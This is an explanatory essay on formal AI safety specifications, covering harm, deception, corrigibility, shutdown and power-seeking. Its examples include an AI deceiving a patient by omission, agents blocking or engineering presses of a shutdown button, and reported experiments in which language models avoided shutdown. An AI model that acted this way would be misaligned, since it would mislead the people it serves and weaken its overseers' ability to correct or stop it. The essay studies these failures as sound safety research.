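Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, so a clinical trial would show only that 50 per cent of patients survive untreated and 80 per cent survive with either treatment. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, explain how to calculate the range of harm consistent with such data. In the clinic, the range for each treatment is from 0 to 20 patients in 100. A trial could not show which treatment harms more patients, so the figures of 0 and 10 depend on the model's equations and its assumption that allergy is independent of robustness. A reader who approves F has to trust those parts of the world model without direct evidence.

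Richens and colleagues applied their formula to a statistical model of the drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from several trials. In the model, a somewhat lower dose reduced expected harm by 90 per cent and the drug's effect by only 2 per cent. They assumed that the random part of a patient's response would have been the same at every dose, which no trial can confirm.

Sawant and Stensrud also show that comparisons of harm can go round in a circle. Their made-up example has three options for patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active:

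- **No treatment:** one-sixth die and the rest still have latent tuberculosis.
- **Strong antibiotics:** half are cured with side effects, and half develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis.
- **Weak antibiotics:** one-sixth are cured without side effects, and the rest develop a less severe drug-resistant form.

Strong antibiotics harm at most half of patients compared with no treatment, and weak antibiotics harm at most half compared with strong ones. A clinic that accepts any treatment that helps at least as many people as it harms could therefore switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then from strong to weak. Yet weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment.

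The circle depends on changing the baseline. With the formula of Richens and colleagues and a fixed default, each treatment has a single harm score, so the comparisons cannot form a circle. But if F requires each new AI system to be no more harmful than the last one, the baseline changes with each system, and every system could pass while people end up worse off than at the start.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utilities, which trials can measure and always give a consistent ranking. But the ranking depends on the chosen utilities, and in their example, different choices can produce any order of the three options. An average also hides the difference between treatments 1 and 2. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the counterfactual approach but measures both the share of people an action harms and the expected size of their loss. This addresses the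 complaint that simple counts treat small and large harms alike, but it doesn't provide the missing evidence about what would have happened otherwise.

Computation is another obstacle. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an action caused harm is intractable in general, probably taking time exponential in the number of variables, but they expect practical models to be small enough to check every possibility. Richens and colleagues disagree because even the aripiprazole model allows a continuous range of doses.

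Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that no finite specification can completely capture an ambiguous concept such as harm. Young assumes that the correct verdict depends partly on something outside the specification, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The examples of the thief and the shooter make this assumption plausible. But F doesn't need to capture harm completely if it excludes every harmful action along with some harmless ones.

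The formula for harm fits on one line, but to approve its use in F, readers also have to approve the baseline, the utilities, the list of actions, any choice of causal paths and the limit on harm. If the AI affects many people, they also need a rule for adding up harms. Beckers and colleagues point out that a policy that harms 1,000 people chosen at random seems less objectionable than one that harms 1,000 people from the same disadvantaged group. In the clinic, all of this might take a page, but for an AI that advises millions of people, the world model would have to describe how each of them would have fared without the advice.

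### Deception as a matter of behaviour

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), by Rhys Ward, Tom Everitt, Francesca Toni and Francesco Belardinelli, defines deception as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, give the formal version. An agent S deceives an agent T about a statement φ if:

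1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. An agent intends an outcome when some other course of action would suit it just as well if that outcome were guaranteed anyway.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates intention with the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intends to get the money, because he would not start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

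Now suppose that an AI in the clinic earns a reward whenever a patient accepts treatment 2. It truthfully tells an allergic patient that 80 per cent of people recover with this treatment, but doesn't mention the patient's allergy test. The patient accepts, but would have refused after seeing the test. Let φ be "this patient is not allergic". The patient believes φ, which is false. The AI gives everyone the same message whatever their test shows, so by this definition it does not believe φ. If patients were certain to accept, the AI would lose nothing by showing them the test, so it intends them to accept. The AI has therefore deceived the patient, even though it said nothing false.

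This matches ordinary judgement, and *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) likewise notes that the definition covers true statements and strategic omissions. Earlier work also allowed for misleading truths. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) reviews a definition in which the speaker believes the evidence they offer but expects the listener to draw a false conclusion from it.

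The definition is less convincing if the AI is rewarded for short answers and drops the allergy warning to save space. The patient is misled just as badly, but the patient's decision does not affect the AI's reward, so the AI does not intend it. Ward and colleagues exclude such side effects on purpose, even though one legal notion of intent includes side effects that are almost certain. An F that forbids only deception would therefore allow an AI to mislead people routinely as a by-product of another goal.

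The formal definition also differs from the informal one in that it requires S to cause T's decision, but not T's false belief. Suppose a patient arrives with a false belief from an old allergy test, and the AI says nothing about it in order to get the patient to accept. The formal conditions can all hold, although some people would call this taking advantage of a mistake rather than deception. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) extends the definition of actual causation to statements about beliefs, which might allow a future definition to require that S caused the false belief.

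### Training agents not to deceive

Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks the definition and tried it on two small games. In the first game, S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only S can see which. S defends or retreats, and T then decides whether to attack, which T wants to do only if S is weak. S earns 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

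T's best policy is to attack whenever S retreats, so a weak S earns 1 point by retreating and 2 by defending. Ordinary training taught S to always defend, which met the definition of deception when S was weak.

The researchers tested two remedies. One trained S as if its move could not influence T, which removed any reason to bluff. The other, shielding, checked each new policy against the definition and rejected deceptive ones. Both led S to play honestly in the first game. In the second game, S could earn points only by influencing T's guess about a number. The first remedy left S with nothing to learn there, while shielding found the best honest policy.

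In these games, a formal definition of deception worked as a specification that a program could enforce. But the program could check every possible situation because there were only two in the first game and six in the second. It also needed an honest policy to start from, and T's policy never changed. An AI that talks to people would face far more situations, and people change how they respond.

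### Systems whose beliefs nobody can read off

Because the definition concerns behaviour, testers can apply it without the problems of finding a belief inside a neural network. They do have to know how the system would behave if it had observed something different. With a language model, they can change the prompt and compare the answers. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural definition of intention agrees with one based on the agent's beliefs and goals if the agent adapts optimally to relevant changes. Language models often fail to do so, and then the proof does not apply.

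The behavioural definition of belief can also give strange results. In the first game, S defends whether or not it is strong, so it does not count as believing that it is strong, even when it can see that it is.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) warns against inferring deception from a deceptive-looking answer. For example, a program might use one coin flip to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. It will trade and deny doing so a quarter of the time, but nothing in the program makes denial more likely because it misleads. The 2023 definition correctly classifies the program as not deceptive, since coin flips do not adapt to anything and the program therefore has no intentions.

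Shkolnikov suggests comparing two kinds of falsehood. A model could gain by denying a trade it made, but it gains nothing by claiming a trade it did not make. If the model favours only the first falsehood, this is evidence that the gain from misleading people affects its answers. Testers should look at the scores the model assigns to possible answers, because random sampling can pick a false answer that the model scored as unlikely.

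Asking the model what it believes is less reliable. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. According to Shkolnikov, the paper compares a model's original answer with its later answer to a simpler question. Shkolnikov argues that the later answer does not by itself reveal what the model was committed to earlier, because a new question changes the model's internal state.

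Other researchers leave intention out. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) leaves it out because the field has not settled whether intention is a useful concept for language models. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, counts behaviour as deceptive if it causes false beliefs and leads to actions that benefit the AI. This definition is easier to test, but it could include honest mistakes. If the clinic's AI misread an allergy test and earned a reward when the patient accepted, the mistake would count as deception. Counting such mistakes might be acceptable in F, since the patient is in danger either way, but it would make it harder to prove that a useful AI meets F.

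The three conditions for deception are short enough for most readers to follow. To approve them as part of F, readers also have to decide which honest policy to compare the AI with and which statements φ matter. They also need a world model that predicts people's decisions, because whether a patient believes φ depends on what the patient would have done after learning that φ was false. A single rule describes T completely in the first game, but no comparable rule exists for the people who use a chatbot.

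## Formal definitions of corrigibility and power-seeking

Definitions of harm and deception need a detailed description of the people affected. Some researchers would ask for a simpler property, corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people correct it and switch it off. If the specification F contained a mistake, people could then stop the system and repair it. F might also forbid an AI from seeking power, since a powerful enough AI could prevent correction.

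### Five requirements for a shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, expect most AIs that pursue a goal to resist correction by default, because an AI can usually achieve more of its goal if it keeps running and keeps the goal. They study a simple case. An agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent maximises the expected value of a utility function U. The programmers build U from a normal part, Uₙ, which scores the agent's task and may contain errors, and a shutdown part, Uₛ, which rewards shutting down. They want U to meet five requirements:

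1. The agent has reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises Uₙ.

The obvious method is to use Uₙ if nobody presses the button and Uₛ if somebody does. Suppose the agent can leave the button alone or block it. If it leaves the button alone, the programmers press it with probability 0.5, and the task is worth 10 if they don't. Blocking the button lowers the probability to 0.1 but takes effort, so the task is then worth 9. Shutting down is worth 0. The agent expects 0.5 × 10 = 5 from leaving the button alone and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 from blocking it, so it blocks the button.

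A larger reward for shutting down creates the opposite problem. If shutting down is worth 20, leaving the button alone is worth 15. An agent that could raise the probability of a press to 0.9, again by giving up 1 unit of reward, would expect 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might deliberately do harm to get its programmers to press the button.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, suggested making the AI not care either way. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives compensation after a press. If its first action was *a*, the compensation is:

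*f(a) = E[Uₙ | not pressed, a] − E[Uₛ | pressed, a]*

E stands for the expected value. With shutting down worth 0 again, the two actions now score as follows:

| First action | Value if not pressed | Uₛ if pressed | Compensation | Total if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Block the button | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The agent gains nothing by changing the probability that the shutdown button is pressed, so it does not spend effort on blocking a press. If the button is pressed, the agent still shuts down, because its first action has already fixed the compensation and Uₛ favours shutting down.

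### How indifference fails

This agent violates the fourth requirement. Suppose it has to write software for heavy machinery on a building site. The task is worth 9.99 if the machinery obeys shutdown commands and 10 if it ignores them. Uₛ scores any shutdown that leaves machinery running at −1,000, but the compensation then rises to 1,010, which brings the total back to 10. The agent therefore makes the machinery ignore shutdown commands, because that scores 0.01 more.

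It also violates the second and third requirements, through what Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose the task is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. It could instead build a small mechanical arm that presses the button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, when the task is worth 10. The compensation for a press is therefore also 10, so the agent gets 10 either way and builds the arm. If an existing arm pressed the button after heads, the agent would remove it.

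Programmers could add penalties for deceiving people or disabling the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues object that the agent would still have an incentive to find ways of doing these things that the penalties' definitions don't cover. They think a good design would avoid creating that incentive.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) presents a safety layer that gives agents an incentive to protect the layer's key parts. The paper proves that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile universes", but a strong enough attacker could still break it.

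### Obedience, vigilance and caution

A working button does not help people who fail to notice that they should press it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, include the person in a causal model of the kind used to define harm. Their example is a chatbot that earns a reward for the time people spend talking to it. It can influence whether the user asks it to stop, and it can obey or ignore the request. They call a system shutdown instructable if it has three properties:

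- **Obedience:** if the person requests shutdown, the system and any agents it has created certainly shut down.
- **Vigilance:** the system ensures that the person requests shutdown whenever the person's information implies that they would be better off with the system off.
- **Caution:** shutting down would leave the person with an expected utility of at least zero, where zero is a neutral level.

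Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable system gives the person an expected utility of at least zero. A vigilant person asks the system to stop whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, and the system obeys. The person therefore does at least as well on average as if the system always shut down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down would give an expected utility of at least zero. Without caution, a system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

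A shutdown aligned system, by contrast, shuts down whenever this is better for the person, whether or not they ask. One of Carey and Everitt's chatbots manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what they request. It is still shutdown aligned, because it works out what the user wants and shuts down when it should. But if the user came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot would go on disobeying. An obedient system that keeps the user vigilant copes better with such changes. Carey and Everitt prove that, as long as the user stays vigilant, it does at least as well as shutting down, however the user's values change.

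A refinement of utility indifference comes closer to this standard. The agent plans both for getting a shutdown request and for not getting one, as though its actions could not affect which happens. This gives it a reason to build machinery that obeys the request, but still no reason to keep people properly informed.

The definitions of vigilance and caution refer to the person's true utility function. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that if people could write that function down, they could build an AI to maximise it and would have much less need for shutdown requests. Carey and Everitt hope that practical methods, such as training AIs to explain the consequences of their plans, can get close enough to vigilance and caution without a written utility function.

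### Agents without a preference for survival

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about which agents tamper with a shutdown button. The first is that an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. Most of the theorem's conditions are mild, such as that the agent thinks at least one step ahead. A more debatable condition is that the agent doesn't mind tampering in itself.

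This theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference between a short life and a long one. The second theorem shows that such cases are rare if the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley imagines an AI that discovers between zero and five facts and prefers more facts to fewer. Six possible short lives and six possible long ones make 36 pairs. If the AI is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with three facts, it must prefer a long life with four facts to the short life with three. Each short life can therefore tie with at most one long life, which limits the ties to six. In at least 30 pairs, the AI prefers one length of life and may have reason to tamper with the button.

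According to the third theorem, an agent that is willing to wait for a larger reward will sometimes give up something now to control the button later. The more patient it is, the more it will give up. This is awkward because useful agents generally have to be patient.

Thornley's proposed solution is to train agents with incomplete preferences. Someone who cannot choose between two careers may still be unable to choose if one pays slightly more, whereas someone exactly indifferent would take the extra money. An AI could similarly prefer more facts to fewer in lives of the same length, but have no preference between lives of different lengths.

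*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents on small grid games. The agents collected coins and could make the game last longer by pressing a button. The researchers rewarded them for varying the length of the game and for collecting as many coins as each length allowed, and the agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

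Thorstad objects that the training makes an agent give up reward. If a short game offers one coin and a long game 1,000, an agent that chooses each length half the time collects about 500 on average, although it could always collect 1,000. The training removes the bias towards survival, but the agent still extends its life half the time, so it may avoid shutdown on any particular occasion.

Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's theorems show that shutdown is difficult when it matters most. A request to shut down is evidence that continuing would be bad for people, so an AI that cares about people may prefer to stop. Thorstad gives the example of a pet dog that would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when asked. This is a fair reply to the claim that capable agents will resist shutdown in general, but it is less reassuring to someone who has received an AI-written solution from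 an untrusted source, because they can't assume that an AI built with it would care about people.

### Five ranked goals

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate scores instead of one combined goal. In each round of a game, an assistant can act at once, propose an action and wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. In order of weight, it scores:

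1. **Deference:** +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. **Access to the switch:** minus any change in the probability that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if everything it tells the person is true, −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact:** minus the average change in a chosen set of other measures, such as whether the power supply is intact.
5. **The task:** a score between −B and B.

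The weights must be far enough apart that success at the task never makes up for a failure to defer. If B is 1, and any change in the fourth score has size 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. The highest score an assistant can get by acting without approval is −7 + 4 + 1 = −2. The lowest it can get by waiting is 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, so waiting always scores higher. Similar comparisons rule out lies and avoidable side effects. Nayebi proves that every optimal policy in the one-round game waits, tells the truth, minimizes its impact and then does as well as it can at the task.

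Corrigibility does not guarantee a good result. In one of Nayebi's examples, an action has a value of −2 and shutting down has a value of −1, but a careless person approves everything, so the corrigible assistant takes the action and the result is −2. To prove that people benefit, Nayebi has to assume the vigilance and caution that Carey and Everitt defined.

A further theorem covers many rounds, agents that create other agents, and scores that the assistant has learned imperfectly. It bounds the probability of a failure if the safety weights outweigh anything the assistant could gain in later rounds. This gain depends on the discount factor γ, the value of a reward one step from now compared with the same reward now. If γ is one half or more, no choice of weights is sufficient, and Nayebi suggests limiting the size of the rewards. When γ is one half, a reward ten steps away counts for less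 than a thousandth of an immediate one, so an assistant that plans far ahead needs a much higher γ.

The second score is always zero, which is a more basic fault. Nayebi counts the off switch as working if a shutdown command puts the system into one of the "off" states. But the paper's list of "off" states includes every state that can follow a shutdown command, even one in which the system ignores the command and keeps running. The switch therefore always counts as working, so the assistant would lose nothing on this score if a person approved an action that broke the switch. The one-round theorem is still true, because the other scores are enough to prove it. The mistake resembles a sorting specification whose count is always zero, and a checker would accept it.

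Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any program P, one can build an agent that runs P and violates corrigibility if and only if P finishes. A program that could check every such agent could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Turing proved impossible. This limit matters most for agents that an attacker has altered. It matters less for new alignment solutions, because people can reject any that come without a proof.

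### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They describe the world as a finite set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. Their measure is:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*_R(s) − R(s)]

- *s* is the agent's current state.
- *R* is a reward function, which gives every state a reward and represents one possible goal.
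- *γ* is the discount factor, between 0 and 1.
- *V\*_R(s)* is the total discounted reward that the best possible policy for *R* earns from *s* onwards, including the reward for *s* itself.
- *E* is the average over a chosen probability distribution of reward functions.

The formula subtracts *R(s)* because the agent is already in *s* and can't change that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the remaining total into an average reward per step.

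For example, a robot might be online, offline or off. When it is online, it can stay online, go offline permanently or switch off. When it is offline, it can stay offline or switch off, and once it is off, it stays off. If the rewards for being online, offline and off are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the best policy from the online state is to go offline and stay there, for a total discounted reward of 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 8.3. Subtracting the online reward of 0.2 and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ = 0.1/0.9 gives 0.9, the highest reward the robot can get in any state.

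POWER averages this over many reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of *n* such numbers is *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, which gives these results:

| State | Where the robot can settle | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Online | Online, offline or off | 3/4 |
| Offline | Offline or off | 2/3 |
| Off | Off | 1/2 |

One action seeks more power than another if it leads to states with higher POWER on average. Staying online therefore seeks more power than disconnecting, which seeks more than switching off.

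The main theorems concern which actions are optimal for most reward functions. If the three rewards are 1, 2 and 3, there are six ways to assign them to the robot's states. Switching off is best in the two cases where "off" gets the 3, and staying on is best in the other four. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this for agents that maximise long-run average reward. If such an agent could settle in any of several states, then at least half of the ways of rearranging any reward function make it optimal to settle somewhere other than a given state, such as "off". In Pac-Man, for example, being caught leads to a single final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open.

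### From optimal policies to trained systems

These theorems concern optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. A trained network is rarely optimal and may not pursue the reward its developers trained it on. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold for such networks but have not proved it.

Counting "most" rearrangements of the rewards also gives each one equal weight, whereas developers choose rewards deliberately. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values reveals little about what it will do with its actual values. That objection is strong if a developer knows what the system values, and weaker if nobody does.

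Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to extend the argument to trained agents. As Thorstad explains, they assume that training determines rewards only for situations the agent has encountered, and that the agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. Under these assumptions, an agent in a new situation with many options would probably not choose to shut down. Thorstad finds the second assumption implausible because current AI systems apply what they have learned to new cases, just as someone who has learned not to steal goats would not consider it an open question whether to steal an unattended albino snake.

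Experiments have not settled whether language models have a general tendency to seek power. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the most capable models at the time avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them exactly how to comply. Some of the resistance may therefore have come from unclear instructions rather than from such a tendency.

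### Corrigibility and power as specifications

Corrigibility is the better candidate for F because its definitions at least include the people who are supposed to stay in control, while POWER measures only the AI's own options. For example, a robot that shut off both a hospital's electricity and itself would reduce its own POWER. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet know when an agent that seeks POWER takes power away from others.

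F could instead refer to people's power. Turner and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that reduced a person's control over their surroundings behaved like adversaries, while agents that increased it were helpful. But someone would then have to specify which people count, what actions they can take and what goals they might have.

The result also depends on the reward distribution. If "off" always has a reward of 1 and the other two states have 0, the robot's POWER is 1 in all three states, because it can always reach "off". Staying online no longer counts as seeking power.

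The share of reward functions for which switching off is optimal also depends on how the world model divides the world into states. Suppose the model lists eight positions in which the robot could switch off, plus one online state and one offline state, and the robot can move from online to any of them. With independent random rewards, switching off is now optimal for 80 per cent of reward functions instead of a third. An AI that drafts the world model could make almost any behaviour look harmless in this way.

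The definitions of corrigibility treat a shutdown command as a simple event, but on a real system someone has to decide who may give one. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a test that inserts shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work, lets the agent check a request before deciding whether to stop. Such a check can help keep an intruder from shutting the system down, but it also gives a system whose goals favor continuing to run a reason to find fault with genuine requests.

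"Shut down" needs a definition as well. Soares and colleagues ask whether an AI constructing a building should stop all its machinery at once, which could endanger people nearby, or first take down what it has built, which could keep parts of the AI running for days. Carey and Everitt add that an AI might have handed its work to other agents, so switching it off would achieve nothing.

Even with all these terms settled, a system could satisfy the formulas and defeat their purpose. A system that always shuts down immediately can be obedient and cautious. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent that seeks its own shutdown as fairly safe but not very useful. A more dangerous system could manipulate people and still be shutdown instructable, as long as it did enough good to compensate. Carey and Everitt's example is an AI that cures cancer while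 manipulating someone into giving it more computing power.

Nayebi's assistant must not lie and must wait for approval. But among the true, low-impact messages it could send, it chooses the one with the highest expected task score, given how the person is likely to respond. If the task score contains a mistake, the assistant can score higher by picking true statements that persuade the person to approve a harmful action. The clinic's AI misled its allergic patient in the same way.

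## Safety specifications that avoid defining these concepts

The people who write F may not need a general definition of harm or deception. They could list particular outcomes to prevent, or refer to what some person would judge to be good. They could also have a machine-learning system learn from data what counts as harm, and mathematically bound the risk that it is wrong.

### Lists of forbidden outcomes

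*Safety First* quotes Dalrymple's advice to specify the absence of a catastrophe, and perhaps a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water, instead of trying to specify "value". Dalrymple hopes that some manageable set of requirements will keep an AI from doing anything unacceptable, even if those requirements leave out most of what people want.

It can be easier to write such requirements for a whole system than for its parts. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. Nobody can formally define what it means to recognise every object correctly, but people can define safety for the whole car, for instance by limiting collisions.

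Few outcomes can be avoided completely, so F usually has to limit their probability. Dalrymple's sample specification does this by comparing the AI with doing nothing. The choice of baseline heavily affects what such a limit permits.

Suppose an AI runs a city's electricity grid, and F limits the risk of a blackout longer than a day. The world model M contains 10,000 equally likely ways the next year could go. With human operators, 50 of them include a blackout. The AI would prevent 45 of those blackouts but cause 40 new ones, which makes 45 in all. If the AI did nothing and nobody took over, there would be 3,000, including all 45 that happen under the AI. Here is how the AI fares under five specifications that all set a limit of 10:

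| What F counts | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All blackouts under the AI | 45 | Fails |
| Increase over an idle AI | −2,955 | Passes |
| Increase over human operators | −5 | Passes |
| Blackouts that an idle AI would have avoided | 0 | Passes |
| Blackouts that human operators would have avoided | 40 | Fails |

Doing nothing is an easy baseline to beat once a city depends on the AI. The third and fifth specifications both use human operators as the baseline, but the third lets the AI offset the blackouts it causes with those it prevents.

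The time horizon matters as much. A daily blackout risk of 1 in 10,000 meets a one-day limit of 1 in 10,000, but the risk grows to 3.6 per cent over a year and 31 per cent over ten years. A short horizon also misses delayed effects. An AI could meet a one-year limit while neglecting transformers that will fail in the second year. A longer horizon would include those failures, but M would have to stay accurate for longer.

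A badly chosen baseline can even rule out every plan. Dalrymple suggests choosing only among plans that leave nobody worse off than in a world without superintelligence. A commenter on Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems* imagines two people, Gregg and Jeff, who both find it intolerable for an AI to improve a heretic's life. They disagree about who the heretics are, and everyone is a heretic to at least one of them. Improving anyone's life therefore makes Gregg or Jeff worse off by their own standards, so no plan qualifies. A list of physical outcomes such as blackouts avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on who approves.

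Anyone can read the blackout specification and see which outcome it limits, for how long and compared with what. But it would permit an AI that restored the power for one minute every 23 hours. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that simple stand-ins for a complex idea tend to fail when a system optimises for them. They recommend specifications a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to optimise further. This helps with an AI that has no other aims, but a hostile AI could still look for damage that the specifications don't cover.

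Some disasters are also hard to put on a list. Another commenter's example is AI-driven persuasion that leaves everyone effectively insane. To forbid it, F would have to distinguish good arguments from bad ones, which might take a full account of human values. Dalrymple would instead penalise plans that make the world depart from the course it would take if no powerful AI acted. On its own, this penalty would give the AI a reason to control irrelevant things to keep them on that course. Dalrymple would therefore have M represent human decisions as too uncertain even to be assigned probabilities. He expects that the AI could then best limit the worst-case departure by leaving people alone.

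The commenter pointed out that nobody had defined "departure" and that every useful action has side effects that spread. This gap is serious because a measure that counted a new water system as a small departure and a wave of propaganda as a large one would need much of the judgement that the list was supposed to avoid.

### Referring to a person's judgement

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term indirect normativity for specifications that refer to a process for working out what is good, without stating the result. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a simple version, in which the utility of a possible world *w* is:

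*U(w) = how good I would judge w to be, after an idealised process of reflection*

This is not yet mathematics, because "I" and "idealised" have no formal meaning. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, replaces them with two mathematical objects:

- **H** is a model of a particular person's brain. The formula contains recordings of that brain and defines H through an exhaustive search for a model that explains them.
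- **T** is a computer with unlimited time and memory.

U is the number that H eventually produces with the help of T. T is easy to define, since a textbook description of a Turing machine would do, but H has to be located in the world. Someone has to record a real brain in enough detail, and the search has to find a model of the person rather than of quirks in the scanner.

This U doesn't refer directly to our world. But as Christiano explains in the discussion of *Formalizing value extrapolation*, the simulated person could use T to simulate the AI and choose the number based on how it behaves. An AI that tries to make the number high then has a reason to act as that person would want after unlimited time to think. No real computer could finish the simulation, but the AI only has to reason about the likely result, much as people can predict that the simulated person would disapprove of torture.

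A reader of the formula would learn whose judgement counts and under what conditions, but not what that judgement would be. Christiano considers the formula the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results, but not an adequate solution.

Several readers doubted that the simulated person would remain trustworthy. Someone alone with an all-powerful computer might go mad, put off the task forever or change their values. Christiano replied that the person could first create pleasant surroundings and a community to work with, although their values might still change.

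A different objection matters more for proofs. Suppose the formula replaces the brain recordings with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which nobody can recover the data in practice, and defines H by searching for data that match the code. U keeps exactly the same value. People who know where the code came from can still predict that U disfavours torture, but an AI that has only the formula cannot. Christiano answers that the AI could learn from people's predictions about each other, for instance by asking them.

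That might help an AI act sensibly, but it wouldn't be enough for a proof. To prove that S achieves a high value of U, someone would have to derive what one simulated person concludes after unlimited thought.

### Questions that nobody asked

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI) need no brain recordings. They refer to files on a computer:

1. Before the AI starts, a person opens a file called the question and later saves another file, the answer.
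2. The formula refers to the answer this person would have saved if the question file had contained something else, such as "return a good scoring of actions".
3. It interprets that answer as mathematics that gives each of the AI's possible actions a score between 0 and 1.
4. The AI looks for an action with a high score.

Because the answer is mathematics, it can refer to the person's answers to further questions, so the person doesn't have to work out everything in one sitting.

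Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, write out the whole formula. For it to have the intended value, it has to locate all of these among the universes that a computer could simulate:

- our universe, including its laws and starting state
- the question file
- two large files of observations, one from before the question and one from after it, which help to distinguish our world from others
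- the answer file in a world where the question was different

The formula locates a file by averaging over pairs of programs, giving more weight to simpler and faster pairs. One program splits a description of the world into the file and everything else, and the other rebuilds the description with a different file in place of the original. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* says that in most other worlds the first program would return "garbage", but that the cases where it works will hopefully outweigh the rest. Leake and Persson worry that an attacker could plant copies of a file to make the formula locate the wrong one, so they favour the match that is closest in time.

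If the formula locates the wrong file, a proof that S meets F will be about the wrong person's answer, or about something that isn't a person's answer. The observation files make this less likely, but nobody can calculate the formula's result to check, because the formula averages over infinitely many possible universes.

The formula is also hard to read. One reader said the post was heavy on mathematics and light on explaining its purpose, and another made a deck of flashcards to help people understand it. Even a reader who mastered it would know only how the formula finds an answer, not whether any particular outcome is allowed. The blackout specification can be understood in a minute, but it covers one outcome, while QACI is meant to cover everything the person would care about.

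### Assistance games

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-authors proposed a less exotic way of referring to a person's preferences. In an assistance game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and an AI share a reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The AI starts with probabilities for the possible reward functions and updates them as it watches and listens to the person.

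Suppose an action is worth 10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the AI asks first, and the person approves the action only when it is good, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the AI asks even though nobody told it to defer to people.

The result depends on how reliable the AI thinks the person is. Suppose the action is good with probability 0.9, but the person gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time. Asking is then worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.25 × 20 = 6.25. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so the AI acts without asking.

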